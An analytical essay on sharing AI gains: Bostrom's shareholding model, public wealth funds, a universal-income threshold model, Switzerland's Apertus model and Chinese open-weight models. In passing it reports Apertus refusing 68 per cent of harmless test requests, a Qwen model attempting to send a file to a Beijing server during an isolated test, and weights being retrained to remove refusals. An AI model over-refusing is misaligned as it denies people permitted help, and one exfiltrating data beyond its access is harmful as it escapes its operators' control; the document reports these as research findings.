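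For a country of 50 million people with an income of $1,000 a person, buying $1 billion of shares would take 2 per cent of a year's output. If the country cannot find the money, it gets none of the gain in the shares' value, even if its people use the company's products every day and some of them lose their jobs to AI. It could try to borrow, and Bostrom mentions proposals for debt-financed public investment in AI. At 9 per cent interest, a $1 billion loan grows to about $2.4 billion in ten years. If the shares are then worth $10 billion, the country keeps about $150 a person after repaying the loan. If the company fails, the shares are worthless and the country still owes nearly $50 a person.

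### Unequal shares and unequal votes

Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a privately held company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. But nothing in the model ensures that they would, and the governments of the poorest countries are the least able to do so.

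When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that it would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, whom the commenter blamed for making the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion, but rates close to 100 per cent would be incompatible with the model.

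Small shareholders would have little say even if they owned most of the company. If Class C shares made up 1 per cent of the total and Class A shares the rest, Class C holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage through their special share.

Another commenter worried that insiders would use an AGI company for their own ends, for instance by building an AI that favoured them over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials, university administrators and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. People outside the host country have such a reason, because they can't vote in its elections and their shares may carry almost no votes in the company. They do have some other influence through their governments, which can regulate AI products sold at home and can sue in American courts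 if a public benefit corporation neglects its mission.

### Expropriation risk

The more an AGI company earns, the more tempting it becomes to seize. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying and by placing factories in politically important districts, but Bostrom points out that an AGI company would probably employ few people for its size, and that voters might blame it for mass unemployment.

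In an appendix added in August 2025, Bostrom argues that US property law would protect foreign investors better than a treaty. The United States promised to keep cooperating with Britain on atomic energy after the Second World War, but ended the cooperation in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this.

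Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreigners' assets during national security crises. A president could easily describe a race to build AGI as one. The Fifth Amendment also does little to stop ordinary taxes. If Congress raised the tax on company profits from 21 to 60 per cent, shareholders' part of each dollar of profit would fall from 79 to 40 cents. The $10 billion holding would be worth roughly $5 billion, even though the government hadn't confiscated any shares. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose punitive taxes, but a later Congress could break that promise. He accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat arrangement because it could spare their profits from American tax.

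Physical protections are harder to revoke. Companies could put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize all of them. Bostrom also describes data centres that keep running only while enough countries send them coded messages. If the centres needed messages from at least four of nine countries, at least six would have to stay silent to shut them down. The United States seems very unlikely to accept this for its most important military technology.

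These protections may also weaken the regulation that the model relies on. If a company has moved its weights and data centres abroad so that the US government can't seize them, it will also be harder for the government to shut them down in an emergency.

Even if property rights hold, they protect only shareholders' income. Owning shares would not have restored foreign users' access to the two Anthropic models they lost in June 2026.

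### One company with too much power

A LessWrong commenter asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a Manhattan Project the government alone would decide. He regards the risk of an AGI seizing power by itself as common to every model of AGI development, and did not claim that requiring both approvals solves it.

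A government can veto only what it knows about. Bostrom expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials stationed inside the company. However, the more closely the government and the company work together, the less they act as two independent checks. This risk is greatest if there is only one AGI company, because the government would have helped remove the competitors that might have limited its power.

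### Public wealth funds

Governments can offset unequal buying power by owning shares on behalf of all their citizens. Norway already does this through its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. The fund has about $2.1 trillion and owns around 1.3 per cent of both Nvidia and Microsoft, according to the investment platform INDmoney. Its total holdings are worth about $375,000 per Norwegian. Few countries have had that much oil revenue to invest.

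The US government has started buying into technology companies too. OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025) reports that it owned 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel by late 2025. Government stakes in AI developers have only been proposed. OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about giving the government a stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At OpenAI's November valuation, 5 per cent would be worth about $62 billion, or a little over $180 for each American. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of this each year would give each person about $9.

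Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stake ten times as large. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could try to block harmful decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports on a survey in which more than two-thirds of Americans supported a half share.

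The tax would also apply to any company whose annual AI sales later reached $200 million (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). Investors in a young company would know that they would lose half their stake if it succeeded, so they would pay much less for its shares. That would make it harder for newcomers to raise the billions they need to compete with the leading companies.

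Sanders's fund would share AI income far more evenly among Americans, but partly at the expense of foreign shareholders. If all existing owners bore the tax equally, the stake of the country in the example above would fall from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and its $200 a person would fall to $100. Its citizens would get no dividend in return. Bostrom's model is meant to prevent this kind of expropriation, but a public fund that bought shares at the market price would fit it well.

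A government that owns AI shares also has a financial reason to regulate lightly. A government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $6 billion if a safety rule reduced the company's value by a tenth. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be interested in such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Norway's fund has less of this problem because it spreads its money over thousands of companies, all of them outside Norway.

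### When AI profits could pay for a universal income

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026) asks how productive AI would have to become before a government could use AI income to fund a large payment to everyone. His benchmark is 11 per cent of GDP, which would give each American adult $12,000 a year. Sanders's dividend would be about 1 per cent of GDP.

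The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do, which make up 42 per cent of the total, and tasks that only people can do. AI makes machines more productive at the first group, but that group's share stays fixed and no new kinds of work appear. Production requires both groups, so human work remains a bottleneck however good the machines get. Nayebi assumes that 60 per cent of AI income goes on operating and compliance costs. The public then captures a share of the rest through taxes or ownership.

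Let b be the payment as a share of GDP, Θ the share of AI income that the public captures, and c the share that goes on costs. The productivity that AI needs on automatable tasks, as a multiple of its level before AI, is proportional to:

(b / (Θ × (1 − c)))^0.66

With Θ at 14.5 per cent, the effective US federal tax rate on company profits, Nayebi calculates a threshold of 5.6, or between 4.8 and 7.6 under different assumptions about costs. If the public captured a third of AI income, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Going from there to full nationalisation would be a much bigger change but would lower the threshold by much less, to about 1.6.

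Nayebi repeats the calculation with other countries' tax rates. The last column below uses his figures to work out how large AI income would have to be:

| Tax rate used | Share captured | Productivity threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 7.7 | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 | 93% |
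| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

The first three rows are impossible. At the US rate, the public gets 14.5 per cent of the 40 cents left from each dollar after costs, or 5.8 cents. Raising 11 per cent of GDP that way would take AI income of nearly twice GDP, but in the model AI income is part of GDP. Unless a country could also tax AI profits earned abroad, no level of productivity would be enough if the public got less than 27.5 per cent of what is left after costs. The threshold of 5.6 is therefore too optimistic, which strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI will not fund broad payments without stronger public claims on the income.

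Public ownership is one way to raise the government's share of profits. A government that taxed profits at 14.5 per cent and owned 20 per cent of the shares would capture about 32 per cent of profits. It would capture 19 per cent with OpenAI's figure of 5 per cent ownership, and 57 per cent with Sanders's figure of half. But these estimates assume that the government owns the same stake in every business that earns AI income, including the banks and factories that use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of less than half a per cent of US GDP, so owning stakes only in the developers would not come close to funding the payment today.

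Competition among AGI companies would leave less profit for the public to tax or receive as shareholders, but it would pass more of the gains to customers through lower prices. Nayebi warns against treating this as a case for monopoly, since monopolies also leave users and governments dependent on a few suppliers.

Countries that import their AI have less to tax, because companies can book the profits elsewhere. Nayebi discusses one remedy, a withholding tax, which a country collects on payments to foreign companies. It requires no starting capital, so a government that cannot afford shares can still use it. If the country of 50 million spent $2 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $200 million, or $4 a person. Customers there might pay part of that through higher prices.

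## Apertus: a language model built by Swiss public institutions

A government can pay for its own model and give it away, instead of buying shares in AI companies or taxing them. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, a family of language models developed by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. Apertus is fully open, meaning its developers released the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, let anyone download the weights but may keep the rest secret.

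### Building the model

CSCS runs Alps, a supercomputer with nearly 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips that Swiss scientists share. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, received grants of ten million GPU-hours a year on Alps. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so the grants equal about a tenth of what Alps could supply if every chip ran all year. The ETH Board, which governs the two universities, also contributed funding, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

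Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the project with Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that about 20 research staff worked mainly on the first version for six months, and that about 80 other people spent less of their time on it.

The team trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they used only openly available text and left out anything whose owner had objected. Website owners can object through a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Many owners started blocking AI crawlers only after others had copied their pages, so the team applied the objections in force in January 2025 to copies made in earlier years. This removed more than 2.5 million documents. Sanders and Schneier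 know of no other developer that goes as far.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used a method called the Goldfish objective to stop the model from reciting its training data. The method skips some tokens when it corrects the model's predictions. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, it can rarely reproduce a long passage word for word, even one that appeared 128 times in training.

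About 40 per cent of the training text is in languages other than English. The text covers 1,811 languages, but the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, covered only 149. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* rated the claim of 1,800 languages misleading and pointed to mistakes in Italian and Romansh, two of Switzerland's four national languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the model in most of the rarer languages. According to *Lia Rumantscha*, a Swiss news report from October 2026, version 1.5 translates into Romansh much better than before, partly thanks to a translation system from the organisation that represents Romansh speakers.

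### What it cost

The final training run for the first version took about 6 million GPU-hours, or about two months on 4,096 chips without interruptions. Sanders and Schneier assume a commercial price of $6 to $10 per GPU-hour, at which the run would have cost $36 million to $60 million. Schlag roughly estimated the total, including experiments, at 10 million GPU-hours.

That price is too high for a customer this large. In 2025 the biggest cloud companies listed Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the AI chip in a GH200, at around $7 an hour without a commitment, but smaller providers charged about $2 to $3.

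Owning chips is cheaper still. A one-gigawatt data centre that lasts five years costs about $8.5 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. If it has 760,000 H100s, as many as the largest site, each H100-hour costs about $1.30 before interest, idle time and profit.

| | GPU-hours | At $2 to $3 an hour | At $6 to $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, final run | 6 million | $12–18 million | $36–60 million |
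| First version, with experiments | 10 million | $20–30 million | $60–100 million |
| Version 1.5, whole project | 9 million | $18–27 million | $54–90 million |

At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the compute for the first version was worth between $2 and $3.50 for each of Switzerland's nine million residents. Salaries add little, since employing twenty people for half a year comes to $2 million if each costs $200,000 a year. The final training run cost less than half as much as GPT-4's, and perhaps a twentieth as much as the most expensive one as of July 2026.

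The update used nearly as much compute as the original, although it started from the finished models. Xu and colleagues attribute only about 2 million of the update's 9 million GPU-hours to the main training runs. The rest went on later training stages, evaluation, experiments and idle time. For the first version, the final run took about 60 per cent of the total, far more than the tenth to a quarter that Denain and Wu found at three companies. The Swiss team could rely on published methods for a text model, but probably had more to work out when it added images and sound. A government that copies Apertus should therefore expect to pay roughly as much for each new version as for the first.

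These figures also apply only if a country can get the chips. Switzerland had invested in supercomputers for a generation before anyone there proposed a national language model. Even so, the team had to share the Alps supercomputer with other users. For about two weeks during work on version 1.5, another project needed all of Alps, and training continued only on nights and weekends. When the team collected images from the web, some of the web addresses were on security blacklists, and repeated requests to them led internet providers to block an internet address that the supercomputer's other users shared. The team stopped collecting images until it had built a filter.

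### The charter, and who decides

The Swiss AI Charter sets out the Apertus team's principles for how its model should respond to contested questions. Its eleven articles cover matters such as personal autonomy, human agency and sustainability. The team drew on direct democracy, privacy and collective decision-making, which it saw as Swiss civic traditions. With version 1.5, it renamed the document the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, a service that runs the model for the public.

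For the first version, the team asked Apertus about controversial issues and used another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to score how well each answer followed the charter. The team then trained Apertus to favour the answers with high scores.

The team used a subtler method for the smaller version 1.5 model:

1. Apertus answers a prompt.
2. A newer Qwen model receives the answer and the charter, and writes advice on how to improve the answer.
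3. The team adds this advice to the prompt and calculates how likely Apertus would now be to choose each token of its original answer.
4. It trains Apertus to match those new probabilities when it sees the prompt without the advice.

Xu and colleagues used 8,354 prompts and ran this step for two hours on 128 chips, which would cost less than $1,000 at market prices. It raised the model's score on their test of agreement with the charter from 56.8 to 66.7 per cent. They left the step out of the larger model because it seemed to harm the model's mathematical ability, and only after the release did they trace the harm to a configuration error. The larger model had already scored 72.2 per cent after ordinary training to be helpful and truthful, so much of the charter may overlap with what most chatbot developers want anyway.

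It is odd for a project about Swiss independence to use Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge whether answers follow a Swiss charter. The team could have avoided this by letting Apertus criticise its own answers. When it tried this, the resulting model followed the charter better, but its mathematics score fell by about 3 per cent. The dependence is limited because Alibaba can't alter a copy of Qwen that the team has already downloaded, but whatever Alibaba trained Qwen to favour may still affect what Apertus learns from it.

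The team consulted the public through a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of the principles. The survey's main weakness is that most people will agree with "personal autonomy" in the abstract. The small sample matters less, since agreement that high would be unlikely if most of the country objected. A harder question would have been what the model should do when autonomy conflicts with safety, for example when an adult asks about a dangerous diet. The respondents also judged a text that the researchers had already written, whereas in Swiss national politics citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can put their own constitutional amendment to a vote. Sanders and Schneier report that the Swiss AI Initiative intends to revise the charter through a broader democratic process.

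Swiss politicians have little control over Apertus either. Public employees lead the project with public money, but Sanders and Schneier found that the scientists kept it independent of political institutions because they did not want to give up authority over their own work. Sanders and Schneier contrast this with public water and electricity companies, which citizens expect to answer to elected officials.

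There is a good case for some independence, because a minister who could rewrite the charter could also bias the model's answers before an election. But many parliaments set a public broadcaster's budget and remit without choosing its programmes. The Swiss parliament could likewise leave the model's content alone and decide how much of the Alps supercomputer the project may use, which languages and public services come first, and how often the team must report.

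Xu and colleagues also answer that anyone who runs Apertus and disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain the model. The charter step is cheap enough that a canton or a company could realistically do this. This option does not help a resident who has to use the canton's chatbot as it is.

### How well it works

The first version was far behind the best models when it came out. Its 70-billion-weight model scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored above 92. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. A researcher at Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that uses Apertus for its clients, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

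Version 1.5 is much better, but so are its rivals. Xu and colleagues tested the larger model against others that people can download, all without extended reasoning (scores in per cent):

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
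| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus has nearly caught up at following instructions but remains well behind in mathematics and programming. Google's Gemma 4 has fewer than half as many weights, which makes it cheaper to run, yet it does better on every test here, including the one about Switzerland.

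The smaller Apertus model compares better with others of its size. It follows instructions better than all of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. It trails that model by 13 points on MMLU, but by only about six on average across the twelve multilingual and cultural tests.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data, which reduces performance. But openness can't explain most of the gap, because OLMo 3.1, a fully open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, scores about 16 points higher than Apertus in both mathematics and programming with fewer than half as many weights. The Swiss rules on website owners' objections are stricter than other developers' and may account for some of the difference, but experience and training methods probably account for more.

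Liip (2026), a digital agency in Zurich, compared Apertus 1.5 with a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest in its family, in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. One person put the same 20 questions to both systems. On a scale from 1 to 6, Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15, and they tied on 12 questions. The gap was wider with real users, where Liip's automatic scoring rated 59 per cent of Apertus's answers and 87 per cent of Luna's as good.

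Part of that gap comes from the rest of the system. The Apertus chatbot used a weaker search tool, which sometimes retrieved outdated documents. Liip also gave Apertus only half as much source text per question, because its tokens cost roughly four times as much as Luna's. So although Apertus is free to download, a small city on a tight budget might find the commercial model both better and cheaper.

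Two other weaknesses matter for public services. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the larger model gave false answers to about 60 per cent of short factual questions, compared with 54 per cent for the first version. The later training stages also made it overcautious. Its refusal rate rose from 3 to 68 per cent on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, although some of those requests were reasonable to refuse. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the first version also reproduced biases found in large commercial systems.

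In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants it to be a trustworthy base that other organisations can build on. This is a sensible aim for a project with a few per cent of a frontier company's budget. But Apertus still has more awkward competitors in the free open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, which people can also adapt and run on their own machines.

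### Who benefits

Some organisations choose Apertus anyway. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own computers to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Its journalists also built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts and helps them find politicians whose later actions contradict their earlier statements. Medical researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models.

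Ticino and Bajour could have had the same privacy by running Gemma or Qwen themselves. Apertus adds a full record of what went into the model. A Bajour editor told EPFL that this was why it suited the newsroom. Medical researchers can use the record to check whether a test question was in the training data, which would make a good score meaningless. A government office can show that the developer respected website owners' objections, which matters under the European Union's AI Act.

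The total number of users is hard to judge. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but one developer can download a model repeatedly and never use it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. Liip had not yet used Apertus for a client.

The clearest benefit is therefore being able to build with the model, which mostly helps organisations with technical staff. Switzerland also gains people who know how to train large models. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), points out that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies. Ordinary residents benefit indirectly, through faster translation at a migration office or better local news.

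Nobody is entitled to income from Apertus. The Apache 2.0 licence lets any company use, change and sell the model without paying anything back, so if a firm in California profits from an adapted version, Swiss taxpayers get no share.

### Authors and taxpayers

The writers whose work trained Apertus get nothing either. They can object to the use of their work only if they know how and control the website it appears on. A novelist interviewed on a newspaper's site, for example, depends on the newspaper to object. Sanders and Schneier note that commercial developers, despite their record of using pirated books, have begun to pay publishers for some material. They worry that public developers who don't pay for material will have worse data and fail to share the value of AI with people who helped create it.

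Paying every author of the training data would achieve little. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, 15 trillion tokens is about 15 billion documents. Spending $15 million on authors, roughly what the final training run cost, would pay a tenth of a cent per document. The team could use the money better by licensing a few valuable collections, such as medical textbooks or Romansh literature. But the project publishes its data so that others can inspect and reuse it, and a publisher would charge much more to allow that than to allow private use by one company.

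Swiss taxpayers don't pay extra for the rest of the world to use Apertus. One person's use of the weights doesn't limit anyone else's, so Switzerland would have spent the same on a model that only its own residents could download. Outside organisations also help to improve the model. Before the release of version 1.5, 15 organisations tested it and found faults that the team had missed. Commercial developers also collect feedback from millions of users. Proton, a Swiss company with its own AI assistant, has agreed to pass on such feedback to the Apertus team when its users choose to share it (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

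To build Apertus, Switzerland mainly gives up other research that the Alps supercomputer could have done. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how much of the machine Apertus should get. Each government also has a reason to let another one pay, and nobody would be obliged to continue the work if Switzerland stopped. Joshua Tan, who works on the service that runs Apertus for the public, told Sanders and Schneier that most countries have neither the capacity nor the interest to build a large model with their own resources.

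### Keeping up, and the routes Singapore and Spain took

Nobody can take back the versions of Apertus that people have already downloaded, so people can keep using them even if the government or its strategy changes, but these versions will become outdated. The team told the IT company ti&m that it plans two releases a year, and Apertus 2.0 is on its roadmap for 2027. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that this version would be larger but would still train on Alps. The largest AI data centre could do a year of Alps's work in about five days.

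Academics also earn no publications or promotions for much of the work of maintaining a model. Sanders and Schneier report that supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to help give the project a more permanent home.

If Apertus did catch up with frontier models, its openness would become riskier. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so before the release they tested copies with the refusals removed. They describe limited capability as the main defence against misuse, and a public model as capable as the frontier models would not have that defence.

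Singapore chose a less expensive approach that depends more on foreign companies. AI Singapore, a national programme, has developed the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages since 2023. It trained the first ones from scratch, at a small scale, on text whose licences allowed this use. By version 4, it was mostly adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting a model this way costs single-digit millions of dollars, compared with $20 million to $30 million for the first Apertus. But Singapore lost control over the underlying data, which neither company discloses, and now depends on both companies continuing to release good models.

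AI Singapore has since also made a version of SEA-LION from Apertus. Teo said the organization chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. The Swiss team had hoped for this use, and it gives Singapore a base model that no company controls. Apertus is weaker than the other base models, which Singapore still adapts.

Spain, like Switzerland, trained its own model. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built ALIA to work well in Spain's co-official languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician, and released it in January 2025. Sanders and Schneier describe its initial reception as rocky, and a version that followed instructions better came out only in December. Apertus also drew complaints in its first weeks, when some users called it unusable. Its team needed ten months and another 9 million GPU-hours to fix the worst of the problems.

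## Open models: weights released for anyone to run

Public institutions paid for Apertus, but companies train most of the open models that people use. The strongest are open-weight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). The fully open OLMo models, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are far smaller.

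### What each developer releases

DeepSeek attaches the fewest conditions. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion weights, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). A company can change the model and sell the result without paying or telling DeepSeek.

A downloaded copy also protects users from the developer's later decisions. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, it announced that it was phasing out the older V4-Pro and that four days later it would start answering all V4-Pro requests with the new model. Customers of DeepSeek's own service had to accept the switch or leave, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep running it.

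Moonshot sets stricter terms for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in July 2026. Developers may download and adapt it for internal research or to build products, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026), but large commercial users need a paid licence (*China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*, 2026). In early November, Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, K3.1 Pro (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

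Alibaba releases the weights of only some of its models. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under a licence that may not qualify for the European Union's open-source AI exemption, according to *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* by Constantin (2026). In November it kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

People who download these models can run them privately and retrain them on their own data, but they can't see what data the models were trained on. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe "open-washing", where a developer markets a system as open while withholding parts that others would need to scrutinise or reuse it. They point out that DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its earlier R1 model but not the training data.

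Without a model's training data, it is harder to find out why the model misbehaves. In October the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A firm that runs the model on its own machines can block such connections, but it can't search the training data for the cause.

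Ai2 publishes OLMo's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with the training data, the code and copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can trace a phrase in an answer back to matching training documents, or remove some of the data, repeat part of the training and see what changes. This is valuable for science, but most users care more about how good the answers are. Smith and colleagues note that fully open projects typically get less attention and use than large corporate models.

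### How far open models lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better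 guide to the real gap.

The lag also depends on the skill. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which capabilities a model has. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third among all models on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua. Yet British and American government testers found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in such skills at six to seven months in October.

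On some programming tests the lag has almost disappeared. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But small differences on such charts mean little, because the way a company runs the test can affect the score more than the choice of model. Stan reports that Alibaba's chart for the same test lists Opus 5.5 at only 59.6.

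OLMo is further behind, as the Apertus team's comparison showed.

### Who uses them, and what happens to prices

People have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to China's industry ministry. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the site's data cited by Xinhua. By March 2026 the site's users had made more adapted versions of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined.

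Download counts exaggerate use, because automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly. Adapted versions are better evidence of use, because each one takes work to make. The display manufacturer BOE built an adapted version for its factories, where an AI system spots microscopic defects in screens and plans the repair (People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026)).

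Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, Chinese models handled 119 trillion tokens in one week of November, more than those of any other country. That is about 17 trillion a day, while People's Daily reports daily use of over 500 trillion within China, so OpenRouter shows only a small part of the demand.

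Once a developer releases weights under a permissive licence, any hosting company can sell the same model. Hosts that charge much more than their computing costs will lose customers to cheaper ones. This competition also limits what the developer can charge for its own service and puts downward pressure on the price of closed models that do similar work. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) says Kimi K3's prices raised questions about how long American companies can charge a premium. According to Xinhua, K3 costs a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

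Prices are still falling. In September DeepSeek took 60 per cent off its price for input that its servers have recently processed (刘 (2026), *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). In August Alibaba charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Its closed Qwen4-Max costs a quarter less, at $1.50 and $4.50. Even though Alibaba withheld the weights, it could not easily raise the price while DeepSeek and Moonshot were giving away strong models.

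Lower prices are perhaps the most widely shared benefit of open releases, because they reach people who have never heard of open weights. But investors are covering part of the cost. 刘 reports that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, put about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into DeepSeek's first funding round. Prices may rise if investors later demand profits, though competition between hosts will still limit what anyone can charge for models whose weights are already public.

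### What it costs to run a free model

Running a model requires enough chip memory to hold all its weights. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each weight occupies one byte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs eight of them. Together they provide 1,128 gigabytes, leaving 128 for the requests the model is processing.

Running eight chips all year takes 70,080 GPU-hours, which costs about $280,000 at an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour. Four of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could also hold the model. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a report in The Business Times, gives a price of $7.19 an hour for the B300 in late November. At that price, four would cost about $252,000 a year.

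The same calculation for other models, using H200s at $4 an hour, gives these minimum costs:

| Model | Memory for weights at one byte each | Fewest chips | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion weights) | 32 GB | 1 | $35,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion) | 125 GB | 1 | $35,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (552 billion) | 552 GB | 4 | $140,000 |
| A model with one trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 8 | $280,000 |
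| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 2,800 GB | 20 | $701,000 |

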